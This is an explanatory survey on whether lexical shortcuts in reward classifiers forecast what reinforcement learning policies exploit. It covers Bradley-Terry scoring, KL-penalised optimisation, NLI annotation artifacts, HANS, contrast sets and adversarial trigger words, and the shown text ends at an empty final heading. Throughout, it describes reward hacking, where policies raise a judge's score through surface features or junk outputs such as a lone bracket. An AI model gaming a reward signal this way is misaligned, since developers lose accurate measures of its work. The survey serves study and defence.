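# Do lexical shortcuts in reward classifiers predict what reinforcement learning will exploit?

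## Reward classifiers, policy optimization and what a forecast would have to say

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, a second program scores each response, and training updates the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the scoring program is itself a model fitted to human or machine judgements of text, it is called a reward model or *reward classifier*. The language model being trained is called the *policy*.

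Reward classifiers, like the classifiers that sort film reviews into positive and negative, often reach the right label through surface features such as a negation word, words copied from the input or length. A policy trained on such a classifier's scores may learn to produce the feature instead of the quality it stood for. Researchers have catalogued many of these features in ordinary text classification, but they disagree about whether developers can use them to predict, before training starts, what a policy will exploit.

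### How a reward classifier gets its scores

Most reward classifiers learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person has marked the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that Cyril Ramaphosa held the office as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that it is wise to check recent sources. The person comparing the two preferred GPT-4's answer.

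The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a half-trained classifier gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.3. The gap is 1.2, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the Ramaphosa answer is σ(1.2), about 0.77. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to raise the logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the pairs in the data. If the gap on this pair widens to 3, the probability rises to 0.95. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons identify only differences in reward, so adding 10 to both scores would change nothing.

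The same pair shows how a classifier can learn a surface feature. The preferred answer is correct and the other is wrong, but the preferred answer is also longer, at 33 words against two, and it hedges. The label doesn't record why the person chose it. Suppose a simple classifier's score is a weighted sum of correctness (0 or 1) and length in tens of words. If both weights start at zero, one training step on this pair raises each weight in proportion to the difference between the answers on that feature. The difference is 1 for correctness and 3.1 for length, so the length weight grows about three times as much. That ratio depends on the choice of units, and other pairs will correct it if they include long wrong answers that people rejected. Without such pairs, the data cannot distinguish a classifier that rewards correctness from one that rewards length.

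Developers can also use a pointwise classifier, which scores one text at a time instead of comparing a pair, and they can borrow one built for another purpose. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) borrowed a classifier for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true, false or neither. The news article was the premise and the policy's summary was the hypothesis. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigned to entailment, the case in which the premise makes the hypothesis true. For toxicity, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) uses one minus the score from Perspective, a toxicity detector whose training examples came from online platforms,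 not from the policy. Developers also prompt a general language model to act as a judge, comparing an answer with a reference solution and returning a verdict.

### Optimizing against the score

Raising the score is rarely the whole objective. Developers usually subtract a charge for moving away from the starting policy:

average reward of the policy's responses − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

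The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the logarithm of the factor by which training changed each response's probability, averaged over the new policy's responses. If a policy produced only one kind of response after training, and that kind had made up 1% of its output before, the divergence would be ln 100, or about 4.6. The weight β determines how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), the policy that maximizes the objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A response that the starting policy could never write therefore stays at zero probability whatever its reward, but even a small bonus for a surface feature multiplies the odds of responses that have it.

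Practical algorithms move towards this optimum through many small updates, each on freshly sampled responses. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic example. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many recent experiments use, samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

*Best-of-n sampling* optimizes against the classifier without any training. It draws n responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose 5% of the policy's responses have some feature, and the classifier always scores responses with that feature above those without it. With n = 16, the chance that at least one response has the feature is 1 − 0.95^16, so the feature's share of the kept responses rises from 5% to 56%. Best-of-n can therefore preview reinforcement learning with little compute, but the preview is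 imperfect because best-of-n can select only from what the starting policy already writes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used both methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and found that reinforcement learning reaches a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable gain, so the same divergence does not imply the same optimization pressure. They calculated the best-of-n divergence with the usual formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be lower than the formula's value by an arbitrarily large amount. For example, with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, however large n becomes.

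### Cues, shortcuts and hacks

A *spurious cue* is a surface feature that correlates with a label in the data but isn't what the label means. Researchers call it an *annotation artifact* when it comes from the way people wrote or labelled the examples, such as when a worker asked for a contradicting sentence inserts "not". A *shortcut* is a trained model's reliance on a spurious cue.

A classifier can ignore a cue that is present in the dataset. For example, long answers may win most comparisons because careful writers write more, but a classifier that has learned to check the facts gives length no weight when the facts are equal. A classifier can also reward a cue that the dataset lacks. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model, to grade answers to mathematics problems, and it marked a lone "{" as correct on 69%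 of them. Single brackets probably don't go with right answers in any labelled dataset.

The measured strength of a shortcut depends on the texts used to measure it. Lamparth and colleagues approximate the classifier's score as a weighted sum of features over a fixed collection of texts, and use each feature's weight to measure how much the classifier relies on it. The same classifier can show no reliance on length in one collection and strong reliance in another.

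A *reward hack*, or exploit, is a behaviour of the policy. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use the term only for optimization that raises the measured reward while the true objective gets worse. For surface features, it is more useful to include any behaviour that raises the measured reward without raising the quality the reward was meant to measure, such as padding that leaves an answer no worse.

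Policies do not always learn to exploit a judge's shortcuts. One of the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested passed the response "{" on 63% of problems. When they trained an ordinary policy against that judge, it produced only five responses of any known exploitable kind in 76,800 samples, and no exploit became established.

### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

The standard check on a reward classifier is its accuracy on held-out pairs. Those pairs form an *audit distribution*, a fixed collection of texts used to inspect the classifier. During training, the classifier instead scores the *policy-induced distribution*, the texts that the policy writes as optimization changes it. Suppose one audit text in a thousand has some odd feature and the classifier misjudges every text that has it. Measured accuracy falls by only a tenth of a percentage point. But if the policy learns to put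 that feature in every response, the classifier will misjudge all of them.

Accuracy also measures only whether the better response scored higher, not by how much, although the size of the gap drives the policy update. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a reward model with perfect accuracy can still train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write. The opposite case matters more for exploits, because a large bonus for a surface feature lowers accuracy only where it reverses a correct ranking, but it pushes the policy toward that feature in proportion to the bonus's size.

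Experiments support this, though accuracy does help predict the outcome. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels and used each in turn as the ground truth. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with that of PPO, and reward models of similar accuracy could yield quite different policies. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and best-of-n results across 113 reward models. In its 17 PPO experiments, the benchmark identified poor reward models but barely separated decent ones from good ones. Some top-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy when they came from a different line of fine-tuned models than the policy, even if both lines shared a base model.

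An obvious fix is to test the classifier on the policy's own responses. When Wen and colleagues tried this, the correlation rose slightly for PPO, to 0.65, and fell for best-of-n, to 0.64. The change probably helped little because the test samples the policy before optimization has changed it. Lyu and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant exploitable patterns in a policy, then compared two judges with balanced accuracies of 0.98 and 0.93 on the policy's own answers. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one run.

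### Four grades of forecast

"Predicting the exploit" can mean several things, some much harder than others. A forecaster may name the feature (answers will get longer), rank it against others (length will grow more than flattery), estimate the size of the change (from 200 words to 300), or say when it will appear (within 500 training steps).

The least demanding forecast only names the cue that the policy will exploit, and developers routinely make forecasts of this kind. Before training, Roit and colleagues warned that a reward based on entailment alone might produce summaries that copy the article or leave out detail, and they set up measures of copying and length to check. Such a forecast is informative only if it names few cues, since a forecaster who lists every known cue will usually include the right one.

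The best evidence on ranking comes from Lyu and colleagues. They reasoned that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it, so they multiplied the two rates and called the product the pattern's exposure. If the policy writes a pattern in 2% of its responses and the judge wrongly accepts it 60% of the time, a training step of 256 responses yields about three rewarded instances. A pattern with a 90% acceptance rate that appears in only 0.5% of responses yields about one. In all 12 of their main runs where an exploit took hold, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Ranking by the judge's error rate alone identified that pattern in only six. Inspecting the reward classifier by itself therefore provides only one of the two rates required for this forecast.

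This finding has two limits. First, the researchers had planted the patterns, because the unmodified policy almost never produced them. Second, exposure predicts which pattern will emerge first, but not how far each will spread. In several runs, the first pattern later gave way to one that the judge accepted more often.

Research on scale has mostly forecast how much quality improves, rather than which features a policy will exploit. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. Under best-of-n sampling against a small model, the gain in true reward followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. The gain rises, peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls. They chose this form using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. *Revisiting scaling laws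 for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the amount of training data. In its law, the achievable gain grows as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the ceiling set by the data by only about 40%. Neither law includes surface features, so a developer could use them to estimate quality at a given budget but not to predict whether answers will become long or flattering.

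Since 2026, it has been partly possible to predict when a policy will start using a known exploit. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied coding tasks with two known loopholes in *SimHack*, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the policy's attempts exploit one. They fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a small model, then used it to predict onset for a larger model under eight training recipes it had not seen. The median error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the same recipe. The method needs earlier runs in the same environment, so it cannot predict onset from the reward classifier alone.

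Deng and colleagues also found that a policy's initial rate of hacking does not determine when hacking begins, whereas Lyu and colleagues found that it began sooner in close proportion to exposure. The results are probably compatible, since Lyu and colleagues kept the training recipe constant and Deng and colleagues varied it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) forecasts hacking by probing the policy partway through training. Checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time but scored high on the probe reached a hacking rate of 37% twenty steps later. The probe is useful as an alarm during training, but it does not provide a forecast before training begins.

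Three views of lexical shortcuts differ over which of these grades a developer can reach. On the most optimistic view, a developer can identify the exploit in advance from known cues, because training amplifies whatever surface feature the reward classifier already rewards. On a more cautious view, a developer can predict the direction of the change from a cue, but its size depends on the starting policy, the KL penalty and the amount of optimization. On the sceptical view, optimization leads the policy to produce texts unlike any in the audited data, and the exploit may be one that nobody had a reason to look for.

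## Spurious cues in text classification and the tests that find them

All three views start from a catalogue of cues that researchers compiled largely between 2018 and 2020, mostly from natural language inference. The task is useful for finding cues because its labels describe a relation between two texts. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is true, but nobody could know that from the hypothesis alone. A classifier that predicts the label correctly without the premise is probably using a cue.

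### Classifying a hypothesis without its premise

In 2018 two groups independently trained and tested classifiers on inference datasets with the premises removed, leaving only the hypotheses and their labels. If the hypotheses held no clues to the labels, such a *partial-input baseline* would do no better than always guessing the most common label.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. They used fastText, which treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. On SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 premise-hypothesis pairs with photo captions as premises, its accuracy was 67.0%, against 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, with premises from several genres of speech and writing, its accuracy was 53.9%, against 35.4%. Poliak, Naradowsky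 and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network in the same way on ten datasets. It beat guessing the most common label on six, including SNLI (69.0%), but not on the other four.

The largest relative gains came from SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses crowd workers had written. Each worker saw a premise and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan and colleagues infer from the results that workers found quick ways to write these sentences. For a true sentence, they generalized, turning a dog into an "animal", a guitar into an "instrument" and an exact number into "some" or "at least". For a sentence that might be true, they added a plausible detail, such as "tall", "sad" or a reason beginning with "because". For a false sentence, they wrote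 "nobody" or "no", or described someone as "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a photo. "Cat" also marked contradictions, probably because many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since SNLI's guidelines used a sentence about animals outdoors as their example of a definitely true sentence.

Hypothesis length was also informative about the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses had seven or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least twelve tokens were neutral. Workers seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contained only premise words, compared with 0.2% of the others.

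To find the words that mark each label, Gururangan and colleagues used *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(word, label) = ln [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Suppose a dataset has 30,000 hypotheses, divided equally among the three labels, and 1,000 of them contain "nobody".

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Total |
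|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "nobody" | 50 | 50 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Lacks "nobody" | 9,950 | 9,950 | 9,100 | 29,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

The word and the contradiction label occur together in 900 of 30,000 hypotheses, or 3%. If they were independent, they would occur together in 1/30 × 1/3, or about 1.1%. The ratio is 2.7, so the PMI is ln 2.7, or about 0.99. For entailment, the ratio is 0.15 and the PMI is −1.90.

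With three equally common labels, PMI cannot exceed ln 3, about 1.10, but a word that occurs only once in the dataset reaches that maximum for its label. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before calculating PMI. In the invented table, this lowers the score of "nobody" to about 0.84 and that of a word seen once to less than 0.01. Poliak and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label. In SNLI, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" that they counted were in contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping".

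Even the most predictive words were fairly rare, so the 67% accuracy came from many cues that each contributed a little. Rare cues still matter when forecasting what a policy will exploit, because the policy can learn to put them in every response.

Hypothesis-only classifiers can also succeed for reasons other than words that workers overused. In one of Poliak and colleagues' datasets, software had altered sentences by swapping in paraphrases, and bad swaps left some of them ungrammatical. In a hand-checked sample, 88% of the hypotheses that the classifier correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, against 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed. On another dataset, the classifier correctly judged that "experts" were sentient and that "the campaign" was not, which reflects knowledge about the world and is hard to call a spurious cue.

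### Testing a suspected rule where it fails

A hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect a cue that depends on a match between the premise and the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that classifiers were relying on such a match, and described three rules that a classifier might have learned instead of inference.

| Heuristic | A premise entails... | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
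|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

All three rules work well on ordinary data. In MultiNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples that supported the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradicted it. About half of the 261 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A classifier could handle those with a separate negation rule and keep the overlap heuristic for everything else.

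To separate the heuristics from real inference, the researchers generated HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. The heuristics give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. The researchers then tested four classifiers trained on MultiNLI. The best was BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, which scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On the HANS pairs where the heuristics were right, BERT scored between 95% and 100%. On the pairs where they were wrong, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, although guessing would have given 50%. The other three classifiers never exceeded 11% on those pairs.

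People could judge most of the sentences correctly. Crowd workers averaged 76%, and did about equally well whether or not the premise entailed the hypothesis. Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT with 30,000 new HANS-like examples, about 8% of the size of the original training set, and it scored 100% on the pairs it had failed. The failure therefore came mainly from the original data rather than an inability to represent word order. But when the researchers withheld some sentence types from the added examples, the gains were uneven. BERT scored 0% on passive sentences that entailed their hypotheses, probably because the added examples included only passives that did not entail theirs, and BERT had learned to reject them all. Gururangan and colleagues had foreseen a similar problem with deleting examples. If a developer removes all contradictions containing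 "no", the word will appear mostly with the other two labels and become a cue for them.

HANS can only test for heuristics that somebody has already thought of. Its templates also produce sentences that few people would write, so BERT's score of 4% shows how it behaves when the heuristic gives the wrong answer, but is little evidence of how often that happens in ordinary text. This second limitation matters less for a reward classifier, since an optimized policy may write such texts far more often than people do.

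### Editing a text so that its label changes

Researchers can look for shortcuts without first guessing what they are. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to a dataset's test items that changed the correct label but kept most of the wording. The experts, usually the people who had built the dataset, worked without consulting any model, to avoid tailoring the edits to one model's weaknesses. The original items and their edited versions form a *contrast set*.

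One of the originals is a negative film review that praises the director's ambition, calls the gags "copious", and complains that the film "fails miserably" to connect with its audience. The edited version keeps the praise, but the gags become "hilarious" and the film "creates a deep connection". A classifier that relies only on text the edit didn't change, such as the opening praise, will give both reviews the same label and get one wrong.

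BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, and it labelled both reviews correctly in 77.8% of pairs. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edits had not made the task harder for them. Across ten datasets, model scores fell by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. The largest drop, from 79.9 to 54.2, was on DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic.

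A contrast set takes fairly little time to write. For most of the datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand. But a fall in accuracy doesn't identify the cue responsible unless the editors record what kind of change they made. The DROP editors did record this, and the model scored 67.5 on questions with an added reasoning step and 47.3 on questions with the order of events changed. Gardner and colleagues stress that editors can never cover every text near the original, so a contrast set can expose a shortcut but can't show that a classifier has none.

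### What a partial-input baseline can establish

Gururangan and colleagues then tested whether full classifiers, which are also given the premise, rely on the same cues. They split SNLI's test set into examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full classifiers scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The researchers concluded that such classifiers depend heavily on artifacts. The gap is some evidence for this, but examples without helpful cues may be harder for other reasons, and the best classifier probably got much of its 72.7% by using the premise.

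Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model that sees the premise still relies on cues in the hypothesis. Their model, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, reached 70% on SNLI without premises and 91% with them. They picked examples that simple classifiers had labelled correctly and rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct, leaving the hypothesis and its cues unchanged. A classifier following those cues would have kept the old label, but RoBERTa chose the new one in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes. For the sixth, from neutral to entailment, it did so in 42% of cases, and the neutral-sounding hypothesis may still have influenced it.

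A strong hypothesis-only baseline shows that a cue is available, but not that the full classifier, which also sees the premise, uses it. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) explain in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that the baseline is a different model, trained without the premises. They tested the full classifier by replacing each premise with one from a random other example, which nearly always makes "neutral" the right label, and counting how often a prediction of entailment or contradiction changed. Across ten datasets and four tasks, reliance on partial input depended mainly on the dataset. Adding worked examples to GPT-3's prompt raised its accuracy but made it less sensitive to the swap, so a model can score better while relying more heavily on a cue.

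These findings are consistent with the results on HANS. A classifier that only checks whether the hypothesis's words occur in the premise is still using the premise, so replacing the premise with a random one would change its answer. It passes Elazar and colleagues' test but fails McCoy and colleagues'.

A weak partial-input baseline doesn't prove that the data is clean either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this with an artificial dataset that had one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. A with B meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, A with D meant neutral, and the other combinations followed the same pattern. Each code word appeared equally often with all three labels, so neither sentence alone helped predict the label, but the two code words together always determined it.

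A milder version appears in SNLI. Giving a hypothesis-only classifier just the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples it had previously missed. With the noun "camera", for instance, it correctly marked "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction. In the most similar training examples, children in front of cameras were usually smiling, which may explain the prediction.

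### The same tests for reward classifiers

The closest equivalent of a hypothesis-only classifier is a *response-only baseline*. A developer trains a new reward classifier on the preference data without the prompts and measures how often it picks the preferred response. A prompt-only baseline would be pointless because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. As *Poolwise* (2026) shows, any part of the score that depends only on the prompt therefore cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss and pairwise accuracy.

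A high result would be harder to interpret here than in natural language inference, because entailment is a relation between two texts, while part of a response's quality does not depend on the prompt. For example, a coherent paragraph is better than a garbled one whatever the question was. Accuracy above 50% therefore shows only that responses contain information about the label, and a developer still has to find out which features predict it.

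Experiments that remove other parts of the input, or remove the prompt only after training, give some idea of what to expect. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the question from the input of reward models already trained to judge solutions to mathematics problems. Without any selection, a policy averaged 64.4% on four benchmarks. Using a reward model to choose the best of 16 attempts raised the average to 66.5% when the model was given both question and solution, and to 66.1% when it was given only the solution. With four attempts, removing the question lowered the average more, from 66.2% to 65.3%.

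The reward model does still use the question, since attaching a solution to the wrong question, or altering the numbers in the right one, disturbed its scores more than deleting the question did. Elazar and colleagues also warn that a classifier trained on complete inputs may behave unpredictably when part of the input is missing. A baseline trained on responses alone would avoid this problem. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) does report results from retrained reward models, but it shortened the responses instead of removing the prompts. Models trained on only the first 40% or 50% of each response's tokens performed about as well as those trained on full responses. Much of what decides these labels is therefore present early in the response, though an early mistake would explain this as well as a surface cue would.

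Some preference data contains obvious cues. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) notes that in RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, the preferred answers to mathematics prompts put the result in a LaTeX box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A classifier could rank those pairs by checking for the box. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a similar fault in the public code for LoRe, a method for modelling how preferences differ between people. A formatting difference separated the preferred from the rejected response in every pair, and fixing the fault cut accuracy on held-out data from about 98% to about 59%. Statistics linking words to labels also reveal cues in preference data. An automatic search in *UNMASK* (2026) found that apologetic refusals were among the strongest markers of the label in the safety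 part of RewardBench 2.

The simplest counterpart to the lexical overlap heuristic is the rule "always prefer the longer answer". Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the longer response won, which can't be calculated from average lengths. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers, preferred responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and that length alone separates the two groups poorly. But the same 16-character gap could occur even if the rule were 90% accurate, provided the longer response was 60 characters longer in the pairs it won and 380 characters longer in the pairs it lost.

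The rule's accuracy describes the data. To learn whether a classifier relies on the rule, a developer has to score the classifier separately on the pairs where the rule fails, as McCoy and colleagues did. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of pairs and a reward classifier is right on 75% of all pairs. It might be right on 75% of the pairs that the longer response won and 75% of those that it lost, or on 95% and 45%. The classifier has a strong length shortcut only in the second case, but its overall accuracy is the same in both.

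Developers can adapt contrast sets to reward classifiers in two ways. They can make a response worse while keeping its length, format and tone the same, and check that the score falls. They can also change one surface feature without changing the quality, and check that the score stays the same. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the second method to language models that locate errors in records of what an AI agent did. It moves a cue to another place in the record but leaves the error where it was, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined several surface features of this kind in preference models and found that the models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of evaluations.

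Pairs that differ in one feature also measure the shortcut in units of reward, which accuracy figures cannot do. If adding a heading to an answer raises its score by 0.8, the classifier predicts that people would choose the version with the heading 69% of the time, and the same 0.8 enters the policy's training objective. Such pairs are hard to write. Padding an answer makes it more repetitive as well as longer, and cutting it may remove something useful, so the measured difference can include effects other than that of length.

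## The view that known cues name the exploit in advance

The simplest way to forecast an exploit is to list the cues that a reward classifier relies on and expect the policy to produce them. The argument has three premises. First, the classifier relies on the cue, so adding the cue to a text raises its score. Second, the cue is easy for the policy to produce, because the policy already writes it sometimes and needs no new skill to write it more often. Third, optimization increases whatever is easy to produce and rewarded. If the second and third premises generally hold, an audit that establishes the first is nearly enough to identify the exploit.

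The formula for the optimal policy shows how much a feature's starting frequency matters. Suppose 2% of a policy's answers have a heading, a heading adds 0.8 to the score, and the KL weight β is 0.1. If the answers score equally in other respects, the optimum multiplies the odds of a heading by e^8, or about 2,980, and the share of answers with headings rises from 2% to 98%. Suppose instead that a correct proof adds 1.2 but the policy writes one only once in a million attempts. Correct proofs then make up just 14% of answers at the optimum, and in practice training might never sample one to reinforce.

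Either of the first two premises can fail. RoBERTa often did not rely on the cues that a hypothesis-only baseline had exploited, and Lyu and colleagues' ordinary policy never learned to exploit the lone bracket that its judge accepted, because it almost never wrote one. Two kinds of experiment still support the argument. Researchers have searched directly for words that fool a classifier, without using a policy, and have trained policies on flawed rewards to see what happens.

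### Searching for words that fool a classifier

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for words that push a classifier towards a chosen label whatever text they are attached to. For natural language inference, they wanted a single word to put in front of every SNLI hypothesis. The search starts with "the" and runs the classifier on a batch of examples, such as entailed pairs. It then computes the gradient of the loss for the wrong label with respect to the vector that represents the added word. The gradient gives an estimate of what any other word would do:

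change in loss ≈ (vector of new word − vector of current word) · gradient

The search makes this estimate for every word in the vocabulary, tries the 40 most promising words on the batch, keeps the best one and repeats. It never counts how often a word occurs with a label, so it is an independent check on cue lists made by counting.

For entailed pairs, the most effective word was "nobody", which cut accuracy from about 90% to 0.5% or less on three classifiers, including one not used in the search. "Nobody" also has the highest PMI for contradiction in SNLI. All ten words that the search found for pushing predictions towards contradiction ranked in the top 3% by PMI, and eight of the ten for neutral ranked in the top 2%.

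Wallace and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, starting from the counts. They put words with the highest PMI for contradiction in front of entailed hypotheses. One classifier's accuracy on those pairs fell from 89.5% to 3.77% with "naked", 2.26% with "no" and 1.45% with "tv". The "tv" result is the most telling because the word negates nothing, whereas a reader might reasonably take "no" or "nobody" as a negation that changes the right answer. Someone with only the dataset and a table of counts could have lowered this classifier's accuracy almost as much as the search did.

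Counting worked less well for the other direction. On pairs whose correct label was contradiction, the best words found by the search lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average, depending on the classifier, and they mostly turned the prediction to neutral. No word reliably made the classifiers predict entailment. Of the ten words the search returned for that purpose, five ranked below the 85th percentile by PMI, including "conspicuous" at the 22nd. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the classifiers treat word overlap with the premise as the main sign of entailment, which a single fixed word cannot supply for every premise. A policy could supply that overlap, because it writes a new text for each prompt and can copy from the prompt. This matters when developers use entailment as a reward for summaries.

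*MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) did without the labelled examples as well. It used gradients to construct artificial texts that the classifier confidently assigned to each label, then ran the word search on them. The search again found "nobody" and "no" for entailed pairs. Contradictions were again harder to disrupt, with accuracy falling only from 79% to about 67%. The words in the artificial texts had an average PMI percentile of about 70, compared with around 50 for words picked at random. The cues the classifier had learned therefore overlapped with the high-PMI words but extended well below the top of the PMI ranking.

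Sentiment classification is a harder test of the view, because Wallace and colleagues barred the search from using obvious sentiment words such as "amazing". When allowed three words, the search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. The string "u^{b" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5% for a classifier that represents words by their characters. No plausible list of cues contains these strings, though an auditor might have listed "comedy".

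Even when sentiment words were allowed, choosing words by frequency lowered a classifier's accuracy less than choosing them by gradient search. In a small study, *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three frequent words from negative reviews, "bad", "much" and "characters". These words cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 38%, while words chosen by the gradient search cut it to 9%. Drawing random words and keeping the most damaging ones cut it to 11%, so the advantage seems to come from using the classifier to choose words, rather than from the gradient in particular. The figures overstate the classifier's fault, however, because a review that opens with "sucks" is less positive.

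A study of consumer contracts avoids that complication and shows a wider gap. In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to flag unfair clauses in websites' terms of service, then inserted eight words to make unfair clauses pass as fair.

| How the eight words were chosen | Examples | Accuracy on unfair clauses |
|---|---|---|
| No words inserted | | 80% |
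| Highest PMI with "fair" | berlin, android, organiser | about 76% |
| Highest local mutual information with "fair" | payment, provide, please | about 60% |
| Gradient search | opposing, testify, forbid | about 13% |

PMI probably did so badly because about 90% of the training clauses were fair, so many rare words shared the maximum score of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. Local mutual information reweights PMI to favour more common words, which helped. But neither list contained the courtroom words, such as "testify" and "witness", that the search kept finding.

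Wallace and colleagues found a similar result in reading comprehension. They tried to make a model answer every "where" question with "new york" by adding that phrase to the start of the passage. The phrase alone worked 16.9% of the time. Surrounding it with words that have high PMI with the answers to "where" questions raised this to 19.9%, and surrounding it with words found by search raised it to 46.7%.

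Counting therefore finds words that work, but outside SNLI it seldom finds the words that work best. The difference may matter less for a policy trained with a KL penalty, because the search does not penalise unlikely words. Suppose the starting policy would write "zoning tapping fiennes" with probability 10^−15. Writing it every time would give a KL divergence of about 34.5, which lowers the reward by 3.45 when β is 0.1. Always writing a heading that appears in 2% of answers would lower it by only 0.39. The penalty favours cues that occur in ordinary text, which are the cues an auditor can count.

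### Training policies on flawed rewards

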